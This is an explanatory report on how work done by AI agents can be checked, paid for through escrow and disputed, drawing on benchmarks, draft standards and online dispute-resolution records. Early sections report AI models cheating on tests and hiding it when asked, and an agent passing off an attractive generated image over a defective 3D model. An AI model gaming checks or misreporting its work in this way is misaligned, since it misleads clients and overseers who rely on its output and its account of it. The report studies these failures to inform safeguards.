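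In a dispute, an agent's own account of how it did the job should carry little weight. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that when Britain's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

### Who can spot bad work

Automatic tests are the cheapest way to check a delivery, and they apply the same standard to every contractor, but they miss errors that nobody thought to test for. For example, the cleaned file with 1,500 wrong merges would pass a program that checked only that the file opens, that every email address is valid and that no duplicates remain.

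Agents can exploit such gaps on purpose. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at hacking exercises. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed the automatic check 41.5% of the time on average but solved the exercise honestly only 26.1% of the time. Telling them not to cheat, with a list of banned behaviors and a warning of automatic failure, reduced cheating but did not end it. NIST, the US standards agency, used an automated tool to search records of agents' test runs for cheating and had people confirm each case the tool reported. NIST warns that the tool may have missed others.

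A client knows its own business, so it may quickly notice errors that a test would miss, such as two regular customers merged into one. But clients tend to judge a delivery by its appearance. For one Remote Labor Index project, a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was bare and misshapen. A client that looked only at the picture might well have paid. The client also keeps more money if it finds fault, so a deployer has reason to distrust its verdict.

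An independent expert has no such interest, but experts often disagree. In *GDPval*, two experts who judged the same pair of deliverables agreed about 71% of the time. That is modest, because random choices would agree half the time if ties were impossible, and these experts were judging work in their own occupation. Experts are also expensive. Two hours of review at $100 an hour would cost half as much as the data-cleaning job.

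AI graders cost far less than human experts. GDPval's automated grader agreed with the experts about 66% of the time, only five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. OpenAI still describes it as "not a full substitute for industry expert graders."

An AI grader did much worse on the Remote Labor Index. The Center for AI Safety built the grader, which opens both pieces of work, inspects them and decides whether a client would accept the agent's version. The researchers adjusted its strictness until its decisions matched those of human evaluators on four earlier models, then tested it on two new models.

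| Agent's model | Work that humans accepted | Work that the AI grader accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

Even if the grader had approved everything that the humans approved, 65% of its approvals for GPT-5.5 and 56% of those for Opus 4.8 would have been for work that the humans rejected. If it had been releasing clients' money, most of those payments would have been mistakes. It ranked the models in nearly the same order as the humans did, so it could still help a client choose a contractor.

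The center's explanation is that checking such work requires skilled use of professional software, which agents are still bad at. To catch the fake bathroom picture, a grader has to open the 3D project and examine the geometry. Another possible cause is that the new agents worked with a second AI, a critic, which sent work back for revision until it approved the result or the budget ran out. Work revised to get one AI's approval may be more likely to get another's, whether or not a human would accept it.

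Neither problem rules out AI graders for the $400 job. A customer database is text, which a model can read without special software. With the original file and a log of merges, an AI grader could check every merge for much less than a person would charge to check a few hundred. Before relying on it, the parties could compare its verdicts with a person's on a small sample. They would need to repeat this whenever the contractor changed models, since the center's grader failed only on models that were new to it.

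### What happens when the buyer decides what to pay

On many jobs, the client alone judges the work and controls the payment. *Diagon*, the simulated labor market for agents, tests how well this works when the buyers are also AI agents.

The researchers put 25 agents into the market, five running on each of five small, cheap models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GLM 4.7 Flash and DeepSeek v3.2. Each agent had one specialty, such as coding or data science. The agents traded 234 tasks from three benchmarks over 24 rounds, and the researchers ran each version of the experiment ten times.

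In every round, each agent received tasks it could not do itself and put them on the market. Other agents submitted sealed bids, and the buyer chose one based on price, reputation and proposed approach. The winner did the work at its own expense. The buyer then inspected the work without seeing its benchmark score and paid between half and all of the bid. Every six rounds, the market removed the poorest agent and copied the richest.

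Overall, each completed task produced 1.58 times as much surplus (the value of the work, adjusted for quality, minus computing costs) with trade as when agents did their own tasks. The completed work was also better.

Payment was less reliable. Buyers could recognize excellent work and obvious failures. But for work that scored above 0 and below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the correlation between quality and payment was only 0.16, so differences in quality accounted for less than 3% of the variation in what buyers paid. Buyers also underpaid 14% of adequate work (work that scored at least 0.5).

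The researchers tried telling the agents to be honest or collaborative, but neither instruction consistently reduced these payment problems, probably because many buyers were misjudging the work rather than cheating. An honest buyer that can't tell good work from bad will still sometimes pay the wrong amount.

Changing the market rules did not solve the problem either. When agents could see which model their trading partners ran on, they mostly traded with agents running on the same model, and overall quality and wealth did not improve. Quality and wealth both fell sharply when the market replaced agents six times as fast.

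Reputation looks more promising. Agents that paid a larger share of the agreed price tended to end up richer (correlation 0.44). The paper takes this as a sign that the market gradually pushes out bad payers. That may be right, but richer agents can also better afford to pay in full, and a correlation cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

The experiment also shows why very small jobs are hard to police. Bidding, choosing, inspecting and paying all use computing time, which costs the same whatever the job is worth. Contracts for a single task were not viable, so the researchers bundled ten similar tasks into each contract. Similarly, inspecting a two-cent answer could cost the buyer more than the answer did.

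The software in *Diagon* allows a third party to decide the payment, but in these experiments the buyer always decided and the contractor could not appeal. The results therefore cannot show whether an independent arbiter would have reduced the 14%. An arbiter would have had no stake in the price, but if it saw only what the buyers saw, it might have misjudged middling work just as badly. The experiments also left out human buyers and the strongest models, either of which may well judge better.

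The guaranteed half of the price also limits what the results can show about a client's remedies. A buyer could not withhold the full price even for worthless work, and had to notice any defect before paying.

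## Escrow: holding the payment until the work is accepted

When strangers trade, whoever performs first can be cheated. If the client in the $400 job pays in advance, the deployer can keep the money and deliver nothing. If the deployer sends the cleaned file first, the client can copy it and never pay, and the deployer cannot take it back. If the client puts the $400 in escrow before the work starts, the deployer can see that the money is there but cannot have it until someone accepts the work.

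Even with escrow, someone has to decide whether the file is any good, and the rules have to cover what happens if that person decides badly or never answers.

### How Upwork does it

Upwork wrote its escrow rules for human freelancers, but they are a useful comparison because they cover every step where someone might fail to respond.

On a fixed-price job, the client deposits the price of the whole job, or of its first stage, before work begins. According to Upwork's *How payments for milestones and fixed-price contracts work*, the client then has 14 days from when the freelancer submits the work on Upwork to approve it, ask for changes or request a refund. If the client asks for changes, a new 14-day review starts when the freelancer resubmits. If the client does nothing, Upwork treats the work as approved, holds the money for another five days as a precaution against fraud and chargebacks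 (card payments that the cardholder's bank reverses), and then releases it.

The client in the $400 job would therefore have two weeks to check a sample of the records. But if the client sees that the file looks tidy and does nothing more, it will have approved 1,500 wrong merges.

A client that finds the errors in time can end the contract and ask for its money back. Upwork's *How to get a refund of a deposit you've paid* describes the steps:

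1. The freelancer has seven days to respond. If they don't, the client gets the refund.
2. If the freelancer disputes the request, the client has five days to answer. If it doesn't, the freelancer gets the amount they asked for.
3. If the client contests the claim, Upwork looks at what both sides have sent and proposes a resolution, typically within two business days. Each side then has two days to accept it.
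4. If they don't both accept, they can go to arbitration, where an outside arbitrator makes a binding decision. They have seven days to agree to this and pay the fee.

If the client complained on the last day of the review and everyone used all the time allowed, the case would take about 37 days to reach an arbitrator.

Upwork's own proposal is not binding. On the company's forum, Dee S (2024), a client unhappy with a freelancer's work, quotes an Upwork mediator as saying that the company must stay neutral as an escrow agent and cannot judge "the quality or completeness of work."

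If only one side pays for arbitration, the last step, Upwork gives that side the held money. If neither pays, the client gets it. Suppose each side's share of the fee were $150. On the $400 job, a freelancer who had done good work would pay, and the client would then have to pay too or lose the $400. On a $100 job, nobody would spend $150 to recover $100, so a client that rejected every proposal would probably get its money back even if the work was good.

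### ERC-8183, a draft standard for agents' jobs

Upwork's staff run its escrow. On a blockchain, a smart contract (a program that holds money and moves it according to fixed rules) can do much of the same work. The draft *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a common design for such programs on the Ethereum blockchain, intended for jobs that AI agents do.

Each job has a client, a contractor and an evaluator. The evaluator is a single blockchain address that the client names when creating the job. The job is always in one of six states.

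| State | How the job gets there | Who can act next |
|---|---|---|
| Open | The client creates the job | The client or the deployer proposes a price. The client pays it in or cancels |
| Funded | The client pays the price into the program | The deployer submits work. The evaluator can reject the job. After the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund |
| Submitted | The deployer records a delivery | Only the evaluator can approve or reject. After the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund |
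| Completed | The evaluator approves | Nobody. The deployer has the money, less any platform fee |
| Rejected | The client cancels an open job, or the evaluator rejects a later one | Nobody. The client has back whatever it paid |
| Expired | Someone triggers the refund after the deadline | Nobody. The client has its money back |

In the $400 job, the deployer would send the cleaned file to the client privately and record a reference to it on the blockchain to move the job to "submitted". The reference could be a hash, which is a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. The program doesn't receive the customer records and can't assess them, so it waits for the evaluator, who can approve or reject the work without giving a reason.

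Crapis and colleagues allow the client to name itself as the evaluator for jobs with no third party. A client that evaluates its own job can receive a perfect file, reject it, recover the $400 and keep the file. It can also reject the job just before the agent submits, when most of the work is done. Crapis and colleagues argue that the deployer is safe once it has submitted its work, because the client can no longer take the money back by itself, but this is true only if the evaluator is someone else. The buyers in *Diagon* had to pay at least half of the bid, whereas under ERC-8183 they could have evaluated their own jobs and paid nothing.

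If the evaluator never responds, the client gets a refund, even if the deployer delivered on time. The same deadline covers both the work and the evaluation, so an agent that submits an hour before the deadline leaves the evaluator an hour to decide. A late evaluator can still approve the work until someone triggers the refund, which the client's software could do within seconds of the deadline. A deployer can protect itself somewhat by submitting early and refusing jobs with tight deadlines.

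The client can also attach a hook, an extra program that runs before and after most steps and can block them. A faulty or malicious hook can stop the deployer from submitting work, or the evaluator from approving it, until the deadline passes. The refund, which goes to the client, is the only step after creation that a hook cannot block. Hooks are therefore riskier for the deployer than for the client. Crapis and colleagues advise clients to check hooks for faults, but a deployer should also read the hook before taking the job.

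The draft provides no appeal. Completed, rejected and expired jobs stay that way, even if the evaluator later admits a mistake. Parties who want an appeal have to build it into the evaluator, which can be a program. For example, the program could wait for a second opinion before approving or rejecting the work, as long as it finished before the deadline.

Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, looked for such weaknesses in 12 systems and standards for agents' work and payments. They tested whether each system limits the approval of bad work, and whether a contractor with good work can get it accepted within a set time and cost. None fully passed either test. Four passed the second under extra conditions, four failed it, and it did not apply to the other four, which offer no acceptance service. ERC-8183 and the Agent Commerce Protocol failed the second test because neither gives the contractor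 another route when the evaluator refuses to approve the work.

Some developers have objected to the same features. In a forum thread also titled *ERC-8183*, one participant proposes letting a rejected job return to the funded state, so that the contractor can fix a small fault or another contractor can try. The participant cites Alkahest, an existing escrow system that has no rejected state and lets contractors try again until the deadline. Another participant argues that payment should be the default because disputes are rare in a healthy economy.

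### What silence means

If nobody reviews the cleaned file after it is delivered, Upwork pays the contractor, while ERC-8183 refunds the client.

Paying by default protects contractors from clients that take the work and disappear, but it also rewards anyone who sends junk to many clients and waits for the careless ones to miss the deadline. An operator who has run a system similar to ERC-8183 since December 2025 reports in the *ERC-8183* thread that open markets for agents quickly fill with low-effort submissions unless something filters them.

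The fairer default depends on who the evaluator is. A client that evaluates its own job can avoid a loss by answering, so it seems reasonable to count its silence as approval. If the evaluator is an outsider whose server has crashed, neither party is at fault. A sensible rule would then pass the decision to a backup evaluator. ERC-8183 allows this only if the parties program it themselves.

A third possibility is to keep the money locked until the client confirms delivery. *Extracting functional programs from Coq, in Coq* (2021) describes an escrow contract in which the buyer and the seller each deposit twice the price. For the $400 job, the client and the deployer would each deposit $800. Once the client confirms delivery, it can withdraw $400 and the deployer can withdraw $1,200. If the client never confirms, all $1,600 stays in the escrow contract, so the client loses the $400 it could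 have withdrawn and the deployer loses $1,200.

This needs no evaluator, but it protects a client who receives bad work only if the client is willing to lose money. Once the faulty file arrives, the client is $400 better off if it confirms. A deployer that expects its clients to follow their financial interest can therefore deliver work of any quality and still get paid. The threat to withhold confirmation deters only deployers who think the client might give up $400 out of anger.

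### Release unless someone objects

Other designs pay by default but give the client a fixed time to object, and require both sides to risk money if they disagree. In the scheme that Tomašev and colleagues propose, the agent's side deposits a bond before starting. The work counts as good unless the client challenges it within the dispute period and deposits a matching bond. If software can't resolve the challenge, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides, and the program releases or confiscates the money accordingly. Tomašev and colleagues don't say who receives a confiscated bond. If someone discovers an error after the dispute period, the contractor's reputation score falls but the client gets no money.

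*PACT* (Sharma, 2026), an Internet-Draft, works out a similar scheme in more detail. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft as a proposal to the body that sets internet standards. In this scheme, the client locks up the price and the contractor posts a bond. On delivery, an intermediary should release the payment at once, subject to a challenge window whose length the parties have fixed in advance. Anyone can challenge, not just the client, but challengers must put up a stake, which they lose if the challenge fails.

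The grounds for a valid challenge depend on how the parties chose to check the work. If a computer can repeat the job, as with cleaning data, the challenger must show that the work fails the agreed test. If the job is a matter of taste, a named arbiter decides. If the test and the written description of the job conflict, the test prevails. A client that asked for "a clean database" but agreed to a test that checks only for remaining duplicates could not validly challenge the 1,500 wrong merges.

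A successful challenge reverses "unspent releases", which suggests the client may not recover money the contractor has already moved elsewhere. The contractor also loses its bond, but the client does not receive all of it. The challenger gets its documented costs and a bounty limited to a small fraction of the bond, and the rest goes to a neutral recipient. Sharma offers the bounty because people have little reason to check work if all they can do is punish the contractor. He limits it partly to keep contractors from challenging their own work to collect it.

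### When a challenge pays

A simplified version of these schemes shows when bonds deter bad challenges without deterring good ones. Let P be the price and B the bond each side deposits. The winner takes the loser's bond. Let c be the client's cost of making the challenge, such as the value of the time spent collecting evidence. The decision-maker decides correctly with probability a, whether the work is good or bad.

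Suppose the work is bad. If the client challenges and the decision is right, it recovers the price and wins the deployer's bond. If the decision is wrong, it loses its own bond. Compared with staying silent, its expected gain is

a(P + B) − (1 − a)B − c.

If the work is good, the client can still challenge and hope for a mistake. It now wins only when the decision is wrong, so its expected gain is

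(1 − a)(P + B) − aB − c.

For the $400 job, suppose that each bond is $100 and a challenge costs $20.

| Chance of a right decision | Gain from challenging bad work | Gain from challenging good work |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | $240 | $120 |
| 70% | $300 | $60 |
| 80% | $360 | $0 |
| 90% | $420 | −$60 |

In every row, clients who received bad work have good reason to challenge it, and they would as long as decisions were right more than 20% of the time. However, whenever decisions are right less than 80% of the time, a dishonest client also gains on average by challenging good work, and it keeps the cleaned file as well.

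Larger bonds discourage false challenges. A false challenge is profitable if the panel's accuracy, a, is below (P + B − c)/(P + 2B). This threshold is 95% with no bonds, 80% with $100 bonds and 65% with $400 bonds. If a panel were right 71% of the time, which is how often the experts in *GDPval* agreed with each other, each bond would have to be about $230 to make false challenges unprofitable.

No bond is large enough to deter false challenges if the decision-maker is no more accurate than a coin toss. At a = 0.5 the bonds cancel out, and a false challenge on the $400 job gains the challenger $180 on average, whatever the size of the bonds. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) settles disputes by a wager between buyer and seller, which also depends on the arbiter. Its main security proof holds for certain wager sizes and assumes that the arbiter is more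 likely to rule for an honest party. The paper proves only a weaker form of security for an arbiter that is no better than a coin toss.

Large bonds also discourage honest clients who aren't sure the work is bad. Suppose decisions are right 90% of the time and the client has found a few odd records but can't tell whether the merges are wrong. With $100 bonds, it should challenge if it thinks the work has at least a 12.5% chance of being bad. With $400 bonds, that threshold rises to about 31%. The client also has to deposit $400 on top of the $400 it has already paid in.

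PACT's rules change the result only a little for the client. If the challenger's stake is $100 and the bounty is $10, a client profits from false challenges when decisions are right less than about 77% of the time. Outsiders have much less to gain because they don't get the $400. With the same stake and bounty, an outsider who spots bad work and spends $20 on proving it would profit only if decisions were right more than 92% of the time. The $400 job would probably attract few outside challengers unless the agreed test could settle disputes with near certainty.

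For very small jobs, challenging costs more than it can recover. Upwork accepts deposits as low as $5 (*What happens to the money I deposit for future milestone payments?*). On a $5 job with $5 bonds, a client certain to win would spend $20 to gain $10. No challenge is worth making, honest or dishonest, so the default rule decides who keeps the money. The deployer gets paid for anything it sends if silence means approval, while the client gets the work for free if silence means a refund.

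An automatic test that reduced the cost of a challenge to 50 cents would change this. On the $5 job, challenging bad work would be profitable if decisions were right more than 37% of the time, and challenging good work would stop being profitable above 63%. For the two-cent purchases that agents make, the test would have to cost less than a cent or two.

### What people do with the power to punish

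The calculation assumes that both sides care only about money. Economists have tested that assumption on a related scheme, in which a buyer or seller who lies or makes an unfounded accusation pays a heavy fine. In theory, the threat of the fine keeps everyone honest, so nobody has to pay it.

Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2014), in *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight*, paired volunteers as buyers and sellers. The seller could spend effort to make a good more valuable, and both sides knew its value, but no court could verify it. The buyer announced a value, which set the price, and the seller could accept or challenge it. If the seller challenged it, the buyer immediately paid a fine and then got an offer they should want only if they had understated the value. For example, a buyer who had announced 100 for a good worth 200 might be offered it at 105. If the buyer accepted, the seller received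 the fine. If the buyer refused, there was no sale and the seller also paid a fine.

A buyer who had lied would make money by accepting the offer that followed a challenge, so sellers should have challenged every lie and buyers should have told the truth. But buyers often understated the value by a little, and sellers often let it pass. When sellers did challenge, buyers refused the offer about 80% of the time, at a cost to both sides. When pairs could drop the scheme, most did.

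With smaller fines, buyers told the truth only 34.5% of the time, and pairs kept the scheme in only 36% of cases. A version that gave buyers a stronger reason to be honest reduced small lies, but pairs kept it only 35% of the time.

Fehr and colleagues explain the refusals as revenge, which costs the buyer less per dollar of harm when the fines are large. Their theory, in *Online Appendix for Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2021), compares the buyer's loss from a refusal with the seller's. In the example, a buyer who refuses gives up a profit of 95. The seller loses the price of 105, the fine it would have received from the buyer, and the fine it now has to pay. If each fine were 250, the seller would lose 605, so the buyer would pay about 16 cents for each dollar of harm. In the double-deposit escrow, a client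 that never confirms pays 33 cents per dollar of harm.

In another experiment, reported in *Subgame Perfect Implementation under Perfect and Almost Perfect Information*, Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2014) found that such schemes often fail to produce honesty even when both sides know exactly what the good is worth. They attribute this to people's belief that their trading partner may act irrationally. That explanation is compatible with revenge, since a seller who expects an angry and costly response has reason not to challenge.

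The published version of the study, *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2021), reports a new scheme that accounts for revenge and achieves high rates of truth-telling. It works by giving sellers a grievance in exactly the cases where they should challenge.

Challenges to an agent's work differ from these experiments in two ways. A third party rules on the dispute, so a deployer can't cancel the outcome by refusing it, and the client brings the challenge rather than the seller. But a deployer can still retaliate with a bad rating or by refusing future work, and a client that expects this may let a small fault go, as the sellers did. The participants were people, and it is unclear whether AI agents would be as willing to lose money to punish each other. If agents were less willing, challenges would be safer, but the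 double-deposit escrow would lose the only threat that makes it work.

Nobody seems to have published a dispute rate for agents' escrow in live markets, or checked how often the evaluators were right. ASPERN's count of escrows on Cardano shows that people use the tool, but not how often it fails them. The operator in the *ERC-8183* thread mentions about 20,000 agents and says that building a reliable evaluator for research and creative work took many attempts, but gives no count of rejected or disputed jobs.

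### Losses larger than the escrow

Even if every escrow decision were correct, escrow would do little about the client's $30,000 in lost sales. The client is likely to notice the loss only after its customers have left, and by then the program or platform has probably released the payment. Upwork releases it after 14 days if the client doesn't respond.

A client that noticed in time could still recover only what the two sides had deposited. If each side had posted a $100 bond and the winner took both, the client would recover the $400 price, its own bond and the deployer's $100. Under PACT, with the $10 bounty and $20 in costs, it would get its stake back plus $430. The deployer would have had to deposit about $30,000 before starting a $400 job for escrow to cover the whole loss.

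## What online dispute resolution has achieved

Escrow keeps the $400 safe, but someone still has to settle the dispute over the cleaned file cheaply. Online dispute resolution means using a website or software to settle disputes by negotiation, mediation or a decision. Its record so far comes from disputes among people and companies over parcels, loans and social media accounts. Many involved sums like $400 and parties that had never met.

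### eBay and PayPal

In March 1999 the auction site eBay put up a link to a mediation service run by Ethan Katsh, a professor at the University of Massachusetts. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *The Evolution of ODR*, Katsh recalls that about 200 disputes arrived in two weeks, more than anyone had handled online before.

The pilot grew into a company, SquareTrade, which handled several million eBay disputes over the next eight years. Buyers and sellers first negotiated through web forms and could then bring in a human mediator. The mediator could not order a refund, but sellers had a reason to take part, because a settlement could get a bad rating withdrawn.

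eBay bought the payment company PayPal in 2002 and went on to build its own system, the Resolution Center, which Del Duca, Rule and Rimpfel describe as open to every eBay and PayPal user. A buyer picked the problem from a short list, such as an item that never arrived or didn't match its description, and exchanged messages with the seller. If they couldn't agree, the buyer could ask the company to decide. PayPal could freeze the disputed sum in the seller's account, so the company could carry out its own decisions.

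People often credit this system with handling 60 million disputes a year. The figure seems to come from *Quantifying the Economic Benefits of Effective Redress* (Rule, 2013), an article by Colin Rule, who ran online dispute resolution at eBay and PayPal from 2003 to 2011. Rule was in a position to know, but he gives the number in one sentence, without a breakdown or a count of refunds. He also calls it many times the caseload of the US court system, but his footnote counts only the 294,336 civil cases filed in federal district courts in a year and leaves out state courts, which receive tens of millions.

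The National Center for State Courts' *NCSC's evaluation shows potential for Utah's ODR project* (2020) later presented the figure instead as a total for online retailers in general. The center adds that 90% of the disputes ended without a mediator or judge, which Rule's article does not mention.

The article mainly reports a study of how buyers' spending changed after a dispute. Rule's team took several hundred thousand accounts that were active in one month and compared each buyer's spending in the three months before and after it. Buyers who had no dispute that month spent 108% of their earlier amount. Those who filed a dispute spent 114%, and those who reached an agreement with the seller spent 117%. Even buyers who lost increased their spending by a larger percentage than buyers who had never complained. Only buyers whose cases took more than six weeks cut their spending, and they made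 up less than 1% of the accounts.

Rule concludes that a working complaint system builds trust. That is plausible, but his data can't establish it because disputes weren't assigned at random. A buyer who is starting to buy more on eBay is more likely to meet a bad seller, so rising spending could cause disputes rather than the reverse. The study also leaves out sellers, who may have felt differently about a process that took money from their accounts.

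### The EU site that traders ignored

The European Union opened its own online dispute resolution site in February 2016 for consumers who had bought something online. The site passed a consumer's complaint to the trader, who had 30 days to agree to use an approved dispute body. If the trader didn't agree, the complaint closed automatically. The site held no money and did not decide disputes. EU law required traders to link to the site but not to answer complaints.

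The European Commission's *Application of Directive 2013/11/EU on alternative dispute resolution for consumer disputes* (2023) reports that between 80% and 85% of complaints went unanswered. Its totals for 2016 to 2022 show that few complaints made progress.

| Stage | Number | Share of complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer submitted a complaint | 177,127 | 100% |
| Complaint went to a dispute body | 3,608 | 2.0% |
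| Dispute body completed the case | 1,490 | 0.8% |

*Regulation (EU) 2024/3228* (2024), the European Union law that closed the site, puts the number of cases that went to a dispute body at about 200 a year. The Commission's totals work out to about 515 a year. Dispute bodies completed 213 cases a year, so the drafters may have mistakenly used the number of completed cases.

Many of these complaints were simple. The site's first-year report, reproduced by EU Monitor, lists delivery problems as the most common reason, at 21%. eBay handled large numbers of the same kind of problem.

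Some traders did engage with consumers. The European Commission's *Functioning of the European ODR Platform* (2021) reports that 89% of complaints closed automatically in 2020, but 20% of the users who answered a survey said their dispute had been resolved on or off the platform, and another 19% were still talking to the trader. In most member states, 10% or fewer of the traders refused to take part when consumers went straight to a dispute body. Dispute bodies in 23 countries received about 300,000 eligible cases a year, nearly all of them from outside the platform.

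The Commission redesigned the site, rewrote its notices and let consumers send traders a draft complaint first. None of this raised the response rate much. The Commission's main explanation is that large marketplaces had built their own complaint systems, which made the EU site redundant. Many traders also ignored the duty to link to it. Europakonsument reports that an early check of 20,000 traders' websites found the link on only 28%. The site stopped taking complaints in March 2025 and closed that July.

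### A tribunal that can decide

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decided the Air Canada chatbot case, can make binding orders. This public body works almost entirely online and hears disputes including small claims of up to C$5,000. A claimant starts with a free online questionnaire that explains the law. The two sides then negotiate online, and a case manager helps if they get stuck. If they still can't agree, a tribunal member decides, usually from written evidence, and courts will enforce the decision. If the respondent never replies, the tribunal generally assumes the respondent is liable.

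The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *2024/2025 Annual Report* shows how 4,715 small claims ended in the year to March 2025. The parties settled or the claimant withdrew in 47% of them, and a tribunal member decided 23% after considering both sides. Another 22% ended in a decision against someone who had not responded or had broken the rules, down from 39% in 2018/19. The tribunal turned away the rest.

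Delay is the main weakness. The average small claim took 250 days. Across all types of dispute, the average rose from 150 days to 277 in two years, as new cases grew faster than the tribunal's staff. Ordinary courts can be slower. In English county courts, small claims waited an average of 48.5 weeks, or about 340 days, for a trial in the spring of 2026, according to Legal Futures' *Record number of claims lodged at the county court*. The two averages are not directly comparable, because the tribunal's includes cases that settled early.

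The tribunal is also expensive to run. Each dispute costs it C$2,109 on average, and user fees cover about 4% of its expenses. Small claims cost less than the average, but the public probably pays more to resolve a dispute over a $400 job than the job was worth.

One of the tribunal's cases resembles the $400 job. A homeowner hired a contractor to repair his ceiling and refused to pay the balance, arguing the work was defective. Both sides submitted expert reports, but the homeowner had not let the contractor's expert into the house. The tribunal accepted the homeowner's report and ordered the contractor to pay him C$3,000. The contractor challenged the decision in court and lost in 2024, partly because he had never asked the tribunal to order an inspection. A deployer accused of bad merges should therefore ask early for access to the client's original file.

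### When failing to log in means losing

A duty to respond can hurt people who don't know about it. In September 2018 the small-claims court in West Valley City, Utah, moved its cases to an online system in which the parties negotiate with a facilitator's help. Under the Utah State Courts' rules, a defendant who neither registers in time nor asks for an exemption can lose by default and owe the full amount claimed.

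The National Center for State Courts evaluated the pilot and found that most cases ended about five weeks sooner and that fewer of the unsettled ones needed a hearing in person. *Payday Lenders Are Big Winners in Utah's Chatroom Justice Program* (The Markup, 2022) reports that default judgments in West Valley City rose from about 43% of cases in the two years before the switch to 59% in the two and a half years after it. The rate rose from 46% to 62% when the plaintiff was a lender or other business, but barely changed when the plaintiff was an individual. Five payday lenders filed 83% of all the cases. Cases may therefore have ended sooner partly because some defendants lost without taking part.

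Samantha Thompson was one of the people who lost this way. She owed a lender $671.42 and had 14 days to register. The instruction to register was in the middle of the third page of her court papers, followed by a case-sensitive, 55-character web address. She missed it, and the court ordered her to pay the debt and another $324 in costs out of her wages. The researchers Griffin and Pish, who tested the system for the courts in 2020, had already found in *The Utah Online Dispute Resolution Platform* that users struggled to get from the summons to the website. The courts took a year and a half to shorten the address and add a scannable code.

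The evidence against the online system itself is mixed. The Markup compared one court before and after the change, and the later period included the pandemic. In Orem, a second Utah court, defaults fell slightly, from 51% to 46%. The penalty for not registering looks like a bigger problem than the website. In the other jurisdictions The Markup examined, a defendant who doesn't register gets an ordinary hearing or doesn't have to use the system.

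### Social media disputes in the EU

Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets social media users ask a certified private body to review a company's decision to remove a post, leave one up or suspend an account. The company normally pays for the procedure and must engage in good faith, but it does not have to follow the body's decision.

The largest of these bodies received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026 and made about 10,300 decisions, which took 65 days each on average. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) shows that users won 88% of them. But 72% of the decisions were defaults, which the body made because the company had not sent the disputed content. It sided with the user in 59% of the cases it could review. The problem was worst for suspended accounts. More than 5,000 eligible users complained about a suspension, but the body could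 review the content in fewer than 150 of those cases.

When users won, the platform often changed nothing. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, gives figures for another body, User Rights, where Eder and Russo work. TikTok's final handling of the content matched the body's recommendation in nearly 90% of cases, and Meta's did in about 13%. Users who complained about TikTok got what they wanted 69% of the time, compared with less than 7% for Meta.

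The Irish broadcaster RTÉ gave a more favorable figure for Meta, reporting that the company had carried out around half of Appeals Centre Europe's decisions against it by August 2025. That share excludes cases in which Meta did not respond.

### Freelance sites

Freelance marketplaces are the closest comparison to the $400 job because they handle disputes about services and often hold the money. Upwork's mediators can only propose how to split the money, so a dispute over quality that mediation doesn't settle ends up in paid arbitration.

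Freelancer.com, a rival site, has used a cheaper version. The two sides negotiate and submit evidence, and the site's own staff can then decide who gets the held payment. The site has charged each side 5% of the disputed amount, with a $5 minimum, and refunded the winner. On the $400 job, each side would pay $20, which most people with a good case would risk. But $20 does not buy much of an expert's time, so the staff would have to rely largely on the brief, the messages and whatever else the two sides had the skill to present.

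Neither company appears to publish how often its disputes settle, who wins, or how often its staff decide correctly. This is a serious gap, because freelance sites have probably handled more disputes like the $400 one than any court has.

### Settled, or given up?

A high settlement rate can include disputes that people gave up on. If a buyer complains about a $15 phone case, gets one unhelpful reply and never returns to the site, the dispute has ended without a mediator or judge, and the 90% figure would presumably include it as a success.

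Data from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal show how uncertain it is whether people who leave the process have resolved their disputes. The tribunal's annual report combines agreements and withdrawals, but its monthly statistics separate them. In one month of 2026, it recorded 232 withdrawn small claims and only 22 that ended by agreement. The tribunal explains that many people withdraw after reaching a deal, which is surely true of some of the 232, but others may have given up rather than wait several more months. The tribunal also reports that only a quarter of the sessions on its free questionnaire lead to a claim. It suggests that many of the other users solved their problem themselves, though some may have learned that they had no case or become discouraged.

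Defenders of these systems can point to Rule's finding that buyers kept spending even after they lost a dispute. Buyers who felt cheated would presumably have shopped elsewhere. Rule also found that buyers preferred a quick loss to a long fight over a small sum, so giving up early may sometimes be a sensible choice rather than a sign of a bad process. This argument is reasonable for a $15 phone case, but it is weaker for a $400 job and does not apply to Samantha Thompson, who had her wages docked.

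Official figures can also understate success. The EU site recorded almost no successes, yet a fifth of the users surveyed said their dispute had been resolved. A trader that ignored the official form might still have sent the customer a refund.

The best remedy is to count what people received, as User Rights does in reporting how often complainants got what they asked for. This should be easier for agents' jobs on a blockchain, where anyone can see whether the escrow program paid the deployer or refunded the client. Researchers would still have to find out which payments were deserved.

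### Whether people find the process fair

User surveys are a poor guide to fairness. At eBay, Rule found that satisfaction depended on whether users won, and that the company could raise its scores just by paying more claims. In British Columbia, 80% of those surveyed felt the tribunal had treated them fairly and 75% would recommend it, but only 51% thought it had handled their dispute in good time, down from 67% two years earlier. Only 4% of the people invited completed the survey, and 71% of those who did had brought the claim themselves.

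Cheap dispute resolution for agents' work will probably rely on software to make decisions as well as pass messages, and people may not accept this. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia asked members of the public to rate the fairness of legal proceedings described to them. People rated a human judge as fairer than an AI judge. The gap shrank when the AI held a hearing and gave a decision that people could understand, and an AI judge that did these things could seem as fair as a human who did not. People worried more about whether the AI would be accurate and thorough than about whether it would let them speak.

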